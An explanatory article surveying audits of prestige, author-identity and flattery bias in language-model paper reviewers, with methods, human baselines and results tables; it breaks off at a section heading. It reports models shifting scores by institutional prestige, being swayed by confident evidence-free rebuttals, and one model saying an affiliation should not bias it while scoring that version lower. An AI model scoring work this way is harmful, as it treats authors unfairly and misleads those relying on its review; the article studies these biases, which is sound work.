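# Prestige, author-identity and flattery biases in language-model reviewers of scientific papers

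## Language models as paper reviewers and how bias in them is measured

Journals and conferences use peer review to choose which scientific papers to publish. Researchers who work on similar questions read a submitted paper, assess its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend whether to publish it. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. A language-model reviewer is a model that reads a paper and produces a written review, a score, or both.

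A language-model reviewer's scores can change for reasons unrelated to the science. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested two such reviewers and found that they favoured papers from prestigious institutions, marked down cautious writing and were swayed by confident replies that contained no evidence. The size of effects like these, and whether they would appear with other papers, depend a great deal on how one measures them.

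### From submission to decision

Peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a big machine-learning conference, is fairly typical. Authors submit a paper, and the organisers send it to several reviewers, about four on average in 2025. Each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions for the authors. Reviewers also score soundness, presentation, contribution, the paper overall and their own confidence from 1 to 10, according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The authors may post a written reply, called a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Journals follow roughly the same steps with an editor in charge, but they often ask for a revised version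 instead of accepting or rejecting the paper outright.

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Single-blind review is the most common type at academic journals, especially biomedical ones, according to *Peer review and the publication process*.

Adding a language model to this procedure is easy. Someone converts the paper to text, adds the venue's reviewing guidelines and a description of the score scale, and asks for a review in the usual format. The model then generates the review piece by piece, including a score. It receives the author list, the tone of the abstract and any author reply through the same input as the theorems and tables, and nothing in this set-up separates the science from the rest.

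Before a model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. The hard rating is the single score it outputs. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a model puts 90% on a 6 and 10% on a 7, the soft rating is 6.1. If a different university on the title page changes the split to 60% and 40%, the soft rating rises to 6.4, but the most likely hard rating is still 6. Soft ratings therefore show small shifts that hard ratings often miss.

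### Official uses

Reviewers began using language models without waiting for permission. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of reviews from several AI conferences, which estimated that language models had probably written or modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded in 2025 by banning reviewers from using the models, to protect confidentiality. ICLR and the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence instead adopted models officially, but neither let them score papers.

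At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues used a language model to give human reviewers feedback on their reviews. Their system had five components, all running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, and checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. The system had no access to the reviewer's scores, and area chairs did not see the suggestions. The team randomized which reviews would get feedback, which makes this an unusually clean experiment for its size (44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers).

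Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, 26.6% changed in more than trivial ways, against 9.4% in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but they chose to revise, and keener reviewers probably revise more anyway. In the randomized comparison, feedback added about 14 words per review. Reviewers in the feedback group were also more likely to change their scores after the rebuttal, so a system can influence later scores even if it never assigns or changes them itself.

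AAAI went further for its 2026 conference, whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage pipeline that examines the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. The correctness and evaluation stages could run Python code, and the significance stage could search the web for related work. The system then drafted a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, using credits that OpenAI donated as a sponsor.

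The AAAI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. Human reviewers and area chairs could read it, and authors whose papers passed the first phase could reply to it. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, 53.9% of those asked about the AI reviews found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them better than the human reviews at finding technical errors, but worse for dwelling on minor issues. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. The reported influence was therefore modest, though the survey covers only people who chose to answer.

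### Measuring a bias

Some AAAI respondents praised the AI review as an impartial safeguard against the variability of human reviewers. The pilot could not show whether it was impartial, because the system reviewed only one version of each paper. Nobody knows whether the same paper would have received a different review if it had made bolder claims.

A counterfactual audit supplies the missing version. The experimenter gives the model the same paper several times and changes one feature, the cue: a university name, a phrase, a sentence in the authors' reply. Bias is then the average score difference between the two versions. For *n* papers, with *s(pᵢ, A)* the score of paper *i* under cue A,

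$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(p_i, A) - s(p_i, B)\right]$$

Both scores are for the same paper, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the effect of its quality. This is the big advantage over comparing the average scores of papers from famous and obscure universities, since those papers may differ in quality. Wang and colleagues used this kind of treatment-control design on a stratified set of real ICLR 2025 submissions.

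In this example with invented scores, cue A is a famous university, cue B is an unknown one, and the conference accepts papers that score 6 or more.

| Paper | Score with A | Score with B | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | +1 | accept either way |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | +1 | accept with A, reject with B |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | reject either way |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0 | accept either way |

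The differences add up to 2, so the mean shift is *D* = 2/4 = 0.5 points. The win rate is the share of papers on which A beats B, and it depends on how ties are counted. A wins on two of the four papers, so its win rate is 50%, or 100% if ties are dropped, or 75% if each tie counts as half a win. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the shift. A model that added 0.1 points to every paper from the famous university would have a win rate of 100% but would hardly ever change a decision. In the example, one decision in four changes, that of paper 2, because its score was close to the cut-off. The same mean shift would change no decisions if every paper were far from the cut-off, and a great many if the papers were clustered around it.

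*D* also depends on what B is. Comparing a famous name with an unknown name will usually give a larger *D* than comparing it with no name. The two versions also have to differ only in the cue. This is easy when swapping one university for another, but harder when swapping "clearly shows" for "may suggest", because that also changes the strength of the claim, and a reviewer has good reason to care whether a claim is stronger than its evidence.

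Language models usually pick their output partly at random, so paper 2 might score 5 on one run and 6 on the next with nothing changed. With one run per version, the +1 difference could come from prestige or chance. Running each version many times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Comparing version B against itself shows how large a difference chance alone produces. Human review has the same problem on a larger scale. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions.

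Repeated runs fix only one of two problems, however. The effect of a cue probably varies from paper to paper: a famous name may rescue a borderline paper and do nothing for an obviously broken one. Call the standard deviation of the true effect across papers *τ*, and the standard deviation of the score across runs of one version *σ*. If the audit uses *n* randomly chosen papers and *R* independent runs of each version, the variance of the estimate is

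$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nR}$$

More runs per paper shrink the second term but not the first. If *τ* = *σ* = 0.5 points (again invented values), ten papers with 100 runs of each version give *D* a standard error (its typical distance from the true average) of about 0.16 points. A thousand papers with one run of each version use the same total of 2,000 reviews, and the standard error is about 0.03. With only ten papers, it cannot fall below about 0.16, however many runs are added. An experiment with thousands of reviews and a tiny p-value can therefore estimate the effect on those ten papers precisely and still leave considerable uncertainty about the effect on other papers.

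An audit also needs several examples of each cue. If it compares only one famous university with one obscure one, the result may be partly due to those particular names.

### The human benchmark

Human reviewers show bias too, but it is harder to measure. A person who has reviewed a paper cannot review it afresh under another author's name. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* adds that venues typically forbid authors from submitting one paper to several places at once, and that experimenters cannot tamper freely with the process because the outcome affects real careers. The best experiments instead send one paper to many reviewers and randomize which version each of them sees.

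Kanu Okike, of the Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Honolulu, and his colleagues tested reviewers at the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* and published the result in *JAMA* in 2016. They made up a manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it, and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Reviewers could opt out of the study in advance. They did not know which manuscript was the test (The Publication Plan, 2016, *Does author prestige influence peer review?*). HealthDay (2016) reported that 46% completed the review.

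That left 119 reviewers. Medical Xpress (2016) reported in *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* that 87% of the 62 who saw the famous names and institutions recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the 57 who saw a version without them. The difference is 19 percentage points (p = 0.02), but the groups were small, and a rough 95% interval runs from about 4 to 34 points. The methods sections were identical in both versions, but Okike told Retraction Watch, in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), that marks for methods, results and similar categories were around one point higher on a 10-point scale when the names were visible, and that the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories.

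Both groups found the same number of planted errors, and reviewers in each group found fewer than one in five on average. With so few errors found, a difference between the groups would be hard to detect, so the result is only weak evidence that the names made reviewers more generous without making them less careful.

The orthopaedics experiment had no version with an unknown author, so it can't separate a bonus for fame from a penalty for obscurity. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) designed the experiment in *Nobel and novice* to separate the two effects. Their test paper was a real, unpublished finance article by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, which held the institution constant. The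 paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript. In two of the five conditions, the invitation named either Smith or Inoua as the corresponding author. In the other three, the invitation named nobody, and the manuscript showed Smith, Inoua or no author. Only these three isolate the name's effect on the reviews, because a name in the invitation also affects who agrees to review. Among those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

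The journal received 534 reports, 313 of them in the three clean conditions. Here is how those reviewers judged the paper:

| Author on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (unknown) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| none | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The rejection rate was about 43 percentage points lower under Smith's name than under Inoua's. Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rate by roughly 26 points and Inoua's raised it by 17. This is close to a changed decision, since 93% of the papers that this journal sent back for revision in the first round in 2018–2020 were eventually published. Reviewers also agreed more readily that the data supported the conclusions when Smith's name was on the paper, although the data and conclusions were the same.

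Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which people who know that an author's earlier work was good assume that the new work is good too. Flattery does not explain the bias well, because the reviewers were anonymous to the authors and had nothing to gain from pleasing a laureate. More experienced reviewers showed the same bias as less experienced ones.

When the invitation named the unknown author, Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder than those who learned his name later, which partly offset the penalty. Compared with this arrangement, which is closer to ordinary single-blind review, full anonymity still helped him, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Huber and colleagues later published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

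Both experiments used many reviewers but only one paper each, which is an obvious weakness by the standard of the variance formula. Huber and colleagues can be confident that Smith's name helped this finance article, but they can't tell from one article how much a laureate's name helps the average one. Evidence from larger sets of papers is mixed. *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference where reviewers who could see names were significantly more likely than double-blind reviewers to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. But Okike acknowledged that several earlier randomized trials, including some published in *JAMA* in 1998, had found no such bias. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports an experiment with 4,147 scientists that found little such bias.

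Differences in the strength of the cue and in the reviewer's task probably explain some of this conflict. A Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger signal than a good university's, and rating an abstract alone is a different task from defending a verdict on a whole paper. So a claim that a language model is more biased or less biased than people needs a human comparison with a similar cue and task. The 43-point swing, for example, is a poor baseline for a model that has seen only the name of a well-known university.

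## How an author's institution changes the score

In an early experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2024, von Wedel and colleagues looked for affiliation bias in a language model's reviews of abstracts instead of whole papers. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a case where affiliation had a statistically detectable effect, and adds that such effects are sometimes small.

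Four later audits used whole papers. Three found that language-model reviewers favour prestigious institutions, and one found no effect. Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are put on the same ten-point scale. Listing the author at a famous university rather than an obscure one raises the average score by 0 to 0.2 points. Telling the model outright that a paper comes from a leading lab rather than a little-known one raises it by about one point.

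### Nine models and sixteen universities

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the most models. They took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, twelve from each of 21 sub-fields, half of them accepted and half rejected. Under each title they put one invented author and one university, followed by the abstract and the full text. They asked the models for a brief and extremely critical review with an overall rating from 1 to 10.

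The eight higher-ranked institutions were MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Peking and Tsinghua. The eight lower-ranked ones were Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, Dong A in Vietnam, Lagos in Nigeria, Gondar in Ethiopia and Midlands State in Zimbabwe. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, giving 16 versions of a paper in each group and 256 comparisons between the groups.

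The author's name is matched to the university's country, so comparing MIT with Midlands State also changes the author's apparent nationality. The MIT author is Liam Smith or Olivia Johnson, and the Midlands State author is Tatenda Moyo or Tariro Ndlovu. Some pairs of universities, such as MIT and Savannah State, are in the same country and use the same two names. GPT-4o mini rated the paper higher under MIT than under Savannah State on 51 papers and lower on 13. When the comparison was with Midlands State, it rated the paper higher under MIT on 56 papers and lower on 10. Nationality may add a little to the gap, but most of it remains when only the university changes.

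The audit reports both hard and soft ratings. For the hard rating, the model always picked the most probable next piece of text. The team then kept the review text *ĉ* from that run to calculate the soft rating:

$$\text{soft}(p, m) = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r \cdot P(r \mid \hat{c}, p, m)$$

Here *p* is the paper, *m* is the author line and *P* is the probability the model assigns to rating *r*. The rating comes after the review in the output, so a university can change the rating directly, or indirectly by changing the praise and criticism that precede it. Soft ratings exist only for the seven models the team ran on its own hardware, not for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite or GPT-4o mini.

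Here are the win rates for six of the nine models on the papers that ICLR accepted. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the higher-ranked university won, lost and tied against the lower-ranked one.

| Model | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 / 67.4 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 / 67.5 | 49.8 / 29.6 / 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 / 78.5 | – |
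| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 / 80.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 / 4.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 / 94.2 | 68.6 / 26.6 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 / 97.2 | 56.8 / 27.7 / 15.5 |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, for both accepted and rejected papers. Lower-ranked universities also won some comparisons, probably because almost any change to a prompt can change the review. The gap between the two win rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

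Ministral 8B looks nearly neutral on hard ratings and heavily biased on soft ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to behave acceptably, may hide the bias in the final score without removing it. A simpler explanation is that the team rounded soft ratings to two decimals, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win and nearly every tie on hard ratings becomes a win for one side on soft ones. With ties excluded, higher-ranked universities win 74% of Ministral's hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones, so the preference is about equally lopsided in both, and the soft rating picks up more of the tiny differences. The 68.6% win rate on soft ratings could come from shifts too small to matter. Showing that alignment training masks a bias would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which the audit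 didn't do.

The hard ratings give a rough estimate of the average shift. Most of the rating pairs the team prints differ by one point. If every win is worth one point, the average shift is the gap between the win rates, or about 0.18 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 0.09 for GPT-4o mini and less than 0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B.

The same audit also reports much higher win rates, from 64.5% to 94.2%, in its significance tests. These rates seem to exclude ties. The confidence interval and p-value for Llama 3.1 70B's 90.5% rate exactly match 19 wins in 21 papers, so the other 231 papers presumably tied. The direction of the bias is well established even for this model, but a reader who saw only the 90.5% would badly overestimate how often the university makes a difference.

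Some of the reviews mention the university. Gemini's reviews sometimes listed a lower-ranked affiliation as a concern about the authors' resources, but never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ 32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, called the affiliation "a good sign" on several papers from Carnegie Mellon or MIT. On one paper it wrote that it didn't recognise Dong A as a top institution, "but that shouldn't bias the review". It gave that version a 6 and the MIT version a 7. A few cases went the other way. One paper got a 7 under MIT and an 8 under Savannah State, after the model speculated that the Savannah State version might be the authors' first submission to a top venue. The team picked these excerpts, so they don't show how often such reasoning determines a score.

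### From scores to decisions

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether these shifts would change which papers are accepted. For each model, they set a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They describe it as the 31.7th percentile of the model's ratings when the paper had no author, but that would accept about two-thirds of the papers, so they may have meant the top 31.7%. They then added an author and counted how many decisions changed.

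| Model | Accept becomes reject: higher-ranked | Accept becomes reject: lower-ranked | Reject becomes accept: higher-ranked | Reject becomes accept: lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.1% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

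The effect of prestige is the difference between neighbouring columns. It is smaller than the 21.4% for QwQ, because that model tends to raise its scores when any author is named, and most of those papers would also have been accepted with a lower-ranked university. The two DeepSeek models tend to do the opposite and reject more papers once an author is named, even a prestigious one. Compared with a higher-ranked university, a lower-ranked one leads the models to reject 4 to 7 percentage points more of the initially accepted papers and to accept 2 to 6 points fewer of the initially rejected ones. Differences of this size still affect many papers at a conference with thousands of submissions.

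Human decisions at the same conference offer a rough comparison. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, of which 10,416 were borderline, with scores too close to settle the outcome. Among borderline papers with the same reviewer scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with one. Nearly all of this gap comes from papers already public as preprints, whose authors an area chair could identify. The gap is smaller than the differences for the models, but it covers only the last step, after reviewers have given their scores. The study is also observational, so papers with equal scores may still differ in quality in ways an area chair might notice.

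### One model and 402,500 responses

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one model, GPT-4o-mini, on ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*). They paired each article with every combination of 40 invented names and four universities: Harvard and nearby Bridgewater State, and Stanford and nearby California State University, Stanislaus. They ran each version 50 times with each of five prompts, which produced 400,000 responses. Versions with no author added another 2,500.

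Two of the prompts asked the model to act as an editor, give the paper a quality score from 1 to 100 and decide whether to reject it without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). The other three asked the model to act as a specialist reviewer and give a quality score, comments and a recommendation. These three also included recent *PNAS* abstracts from the paper's field. Before the experiment, GPT-4o-mini could name the people who wrote six of the ten papers, so the team altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

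A lower-prestige university reduced a paper's editor score by about 1.0% and its reviewer score by about 0.6%. A 1.0% penalty is at most one point on a 100-point scale, or 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This is close to the rough estimate of 0.09 points for the same model in the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, although the papers, fields and universities differed.

The first version of *Prestige over merit*, from September 2025, reported in its abstract that papers from low-prestige institutions had a significantly higher risk of rejection, and highlighted the biological sciences in its results. The August 2026 revision describes most of the rejection effects as fragile. Overall, a low-prestige university raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, from 6.7% to 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.045. In the biological sciences alone, the increase was 1.6 points, but the p-value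 was 0.062. The revision also applies the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when there are many tests. Without it, the 65 tests across fields would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one false positive.

The penalty on editor scores appeared in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. This order fits poorly with one explanation Howell and colleagues offer, that prestige should count most in biology because biologists depend on expensive laboratories. But each field had only three or four papers, so the order may be due to chance differences between the papers.

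The rejection results would probably have been weak however biased the model was. All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were borderline. Desk rejections never happened in the physical or social sciences, yet the overall rate was 10%. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o-mini desk-rejected one biology paper almost every time and the other nine almost never, so a university's name could change almost no decisions. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty on weaker, unpublished papers. That is plausible, but there is little other evidence for it. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the gap in hard win rates was larger for rejected papers in six of nine models, usually by a point or two.

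Ten papers is also a small sample, and running each version 50 times doesn't make up for that. The standard errors account for differences between the 40 names but treat the ten papers as fixed.

### Gender and prestige together

In the audit by Howell and colleagues, gender and race had little effect on their own, never more than 0.3% of a quality score. The clearest result to survive the correction combines gender with prestige. Relative to men, women fared worse at lower-prestige universities than at higher-prestige ones, by 0.6% of the reviewer score (corrected p = 0.024) and by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations (corrected p = 0.013).

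At the reviewer stage, the difference between women's and men's results varied significantly between lower- and higher-prestige universities after correction, but the difference was not significant within either group. The raw estimates suggest that women did slightly worse than men at the lower-prestige universities and slightly better at the higher-prestige ones.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4o mini, and found, if anything, the opposite pattern. They attributed papers to men and women with English names at MIT and the University of Gondar. The female names won slightly more comparisons at both universities, and the gap was no smaller at Gondar. On accepted papers, the female name won 12.3% of comparisons and the male name 9.7% at Gondar, compared with 10.0% and 7.8% at MIT. Across the nine models tested, the effects of gender had no consistent direction. The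 test was small, with only two universities and eight names, and an English name at an Ethiopian university is an odd cue. Still, the earlier finding did not clearly reappear in the same model, so it needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

### Stating the paper's origin outright

In the audits described so far, the model was given only a name and had to rely on what it already knew about the university's reputation. Wang and colleagues told the model directly that a university was prestigious. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, choosing 25 at random from each of four outcomes (oral presentation, spotlight, poster and rejection), and removed anything that could identify the authors. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then scored each paper from 0 to 10, with and without one change. They used the same set-up in separate experiments on wording, rebuttals and slanted summaries of related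 work.

The prestige test varied a single sentence in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the material it has to work on. The sentence said that the paper came from either a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". In a figure caption, the same article describes the cue as a "flagship laboratory" or a "small team", which isn't quite equivalent because a small team can be famous.

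| Model | High-prestige sentence | Low-prestige sentence | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 | 1.06 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 | 0.88 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 | 0.97 |

All four shifts are highly significant. The low-prestige sentence lowered the score of 88% of papers, and the bias appeared in all four outcome groups, including the papers ICLR had chosen for oral presentation. On average, the penalty is about three times as large as the bonus, although Wang and colleagues describe it as more than four times as large. A ratio of four is right only for Gemini 2.5, and for GPT 5.1 the penalty is just twice the bonus.

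Wang and colleagues take the asymmetry to mean that these models penalize obscurity more than they reward fame. The audit by Howell and colleagues also had a version with no author, but there, naming an author raised the editor score by 1.3%, which was more than the 1.0% penalty for a lower-prestige university. A paper from Bridgewater State therefore scored slightly higher than one with no named author. This suggests that language-model reviewers don't all penalize obscurity heavily, and that a large penalty may depend on telling the model that the institution is obscure.

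### An audit that found no effect

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) gave the same manuscripts to two open models that can read figures as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B. The manuscripts were 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, too recent to have been in either model's training data. Most came from a random sample of 50 clear accepts, 50 borderline papers and 50 clear rejects, and the rest were original versions recovered from the Internet Archive. Alharbi removed the author block, acknowledgements and references, then presented the manuscripts with no authors, with authors from highly ranked institutions, or with authors from invented institutions with modest-sounding names. Each score is an average over three runs.

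| Model | No author | High-prestige | Low-prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi concludes that affiliation affected neither the scores nor how carefully the models checked the papers. To test their checking, Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the manuscripts. The models found only 12.1% of them under an ordinary prompt. The odds of finding an error were about the same with a prestigious author (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.19) or a low-prestige author (1.04, p = 0.49) as with no author.

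Those p-values are for finding errors. For the scores, Alharbi reports only averages, with no test or confidence interval. In both models the high-prestige version scored highest and the low-prestige version lowest, as a prestige bias would predict. The gap was 0.06 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.05 for Pixtral-Large, or 0.8% and 0.7% of the score. Howell and colleagues found penalties of about the same size, 0.6% and 1.0%, but reached the opposite conclusion and called them robust. Their audit had far more responses, which made it better able to distinguish a small effect from zero. Alharbi's averages are good evidence against a large prestige bias in these two models, but provide very little evidence either way about a small one.

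### Why the results differ

Here are the four audits on a ten-point scale. The first row uses the rough assumption that each win is worth one point. The second row is an upper limit because Howell and colleagues report percentages.

| Audit | Cue | High-prestige minus low-prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | name and university under the title | under 0.01 to about 0.19, depending on the model |
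| Howell and colleagues | name and university | at most 0.10 (editor) or 0.06 (reviewer) |
| Alharbi | affiliation, invented if low-prestige | 0.06 and 0.05 |
| Wang and colleagues | sentence about the paper's origin | 1.06 and 0.88 |

The odd one out is the audit by Wang and colleagues, and not the null result. That changes which explanations are worth taking seriously.

Compressed scores could explain why the institution had so little effect in Alharbi's results, but this explanation fits Pixtral-Large better than Qwen2.5-VL. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8, while both models, with text alone, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. A model that hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones might hardly react to anything else. Adding the figures raised Pixtral-Large's scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's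 by 0.5 to 0.9 points, roughly ten times the effect of the institution, so that model's scores could change.

A small bias also matters more when scores are compressed into a narrow range and a conference uses them to rank papers. If good and bad papers are only 0.2 points apart on average, a 0.06-point advantage for a famous university is 30% of that gap.

The invented institutions are also a problem, as Alharbi acknowledges. The model can't have learned a reputation for a made-up college, so that condition tests an unfamiliar name rather than a low-status one. This could hide a penalty for low status, but it can't explain the lack of a bonus for high status, because the prestigious institutions were highly ranked. They added only 0.01 and 0.02 points compared with no author, whereas the high-prestige sentence in the experiment by Wang and colleagues added 0.25.

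A more promising explanation is how the model receives information about the institution. An affiliation on the title page is a few words at the top of a long document, and it affects the score only if the model connects the name with a reputation and then uses that reputation. A sentence in the system prompt makes the connection for the model. It also sits among the instructions, so the model could reasonably treat it as guidance on how to judge the paper. On this view, Wang and colleagues measured a real effect, but it is closer to following a suggestion than to responding to an affiliation on the title page. Their result is most relevant to systems that give the model a description of the authors, and much less relevant to someone who uploads a PDF with a title page.

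Besides using a different cue, their audit used newer and more capable models than the others did, and results can differ greatly between models. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, every model was given the same papers and universities, yet the gap in hard win rates on accepted papers ranged from 0.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 17.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Giving GPT 5.1 both an ordinary affiliation line and the explicit sentence on the same papers would separate the effect of the cue from that of the model, but none of the four audits did this.

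In the results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues, open models were not consistently less biased than proprietary ones. QwQ 32B, which is open, had a larger gap than the proprietary GPT-4o mini. Size doesn't explain much either, since Llama 3.1 70B had one of the smallest gaps and QwQ 32B, at less than half the size, had one of the largest. Alharbi's use of two open models might suggest that such models are less biased, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues on transplantation research as evidence that affiliation bias can be weak in them.

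Models can even favour opposite groups. AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mainly those from poorer countries. The much smaller Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the Global North. Sharing is a different task from reviewing, but the result matters for audits whose obscure universities are mostly in poorer countries. In some models, a preference for those countries could partly cancel a penalty for the universities, making the average look neutral.

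AlDahoul and colleagues also found that the models approved every request when requests came one at a time, and showed preferences only when they had to choose between requests. All four audits of reviewers asked for a score on one paper at a time, so they may understate the bias that would appear if a conference had a model compare papers side by side. This is a guess based on a different task, but it would be easy to test.

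### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in these audits are now old. A November 2026 paper by Popov cites work from the same year by Rospocher showing that an author's publication metrics and the tier of their institution affect the decisions of language-model judges. Popov's own experiment covers recent models, but it studies labels on files, not institutions.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) measured how GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four unpublished documents, from 0 to 10, when only the file name changed. The file name was either plain "Document" or attributed the document to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model rated each version 152 times, for 10,944 ratings in total. A label typically changed the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, about the same as the upper end of the affiliation effects in older models. Documents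 labelled with a person's name generally scored higher than those with no label, much as named authors did better than anonymous ones in the audit by Howell and colleagues.

Effects on single documents were much larger than the averages, up to 0.39 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and they often went in opposite directions. Gemini 4 Argon scored "Chen" only 0.05 points below "Sergey" on average, but it scored Chen 0.24 points higher on a short exam answer and 0.35 lower on an extract from a popular book. If institutions work in the same way, a model with an average effect near zero could still treat individual papers unfairly, raising some scores and lowering others because of the author's affiliation, and the authors would have no way to know. Four documents are far too few to say how common this is.

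Popov also tried different ways of delivering one document to Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the file name typed into the prompt through an outside service, a "Claude" label raised the average rating from 3.56 to 4.25. With the text supplied inside Anthropic's own system, the label made almost no difference (5.57 and 5.58). With an uploaded file, it lowered the rating from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one text, and the surrounding software changed along with the delivery method. Still, it is a reason to be careful about applying any of these audits to a reviewing system that delivers papers to the model differently.

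## Fame, seniority and publication record, and why a model uses them

A university is only an indirect clue to how good an author is. A famous name is a stronger clue, and a career stage or publication count has the further advantage that the model can use it without recognising the author. Experiments with these cues mostly find larger effects than the experiments with ordinary affiliations.

### Famous economists

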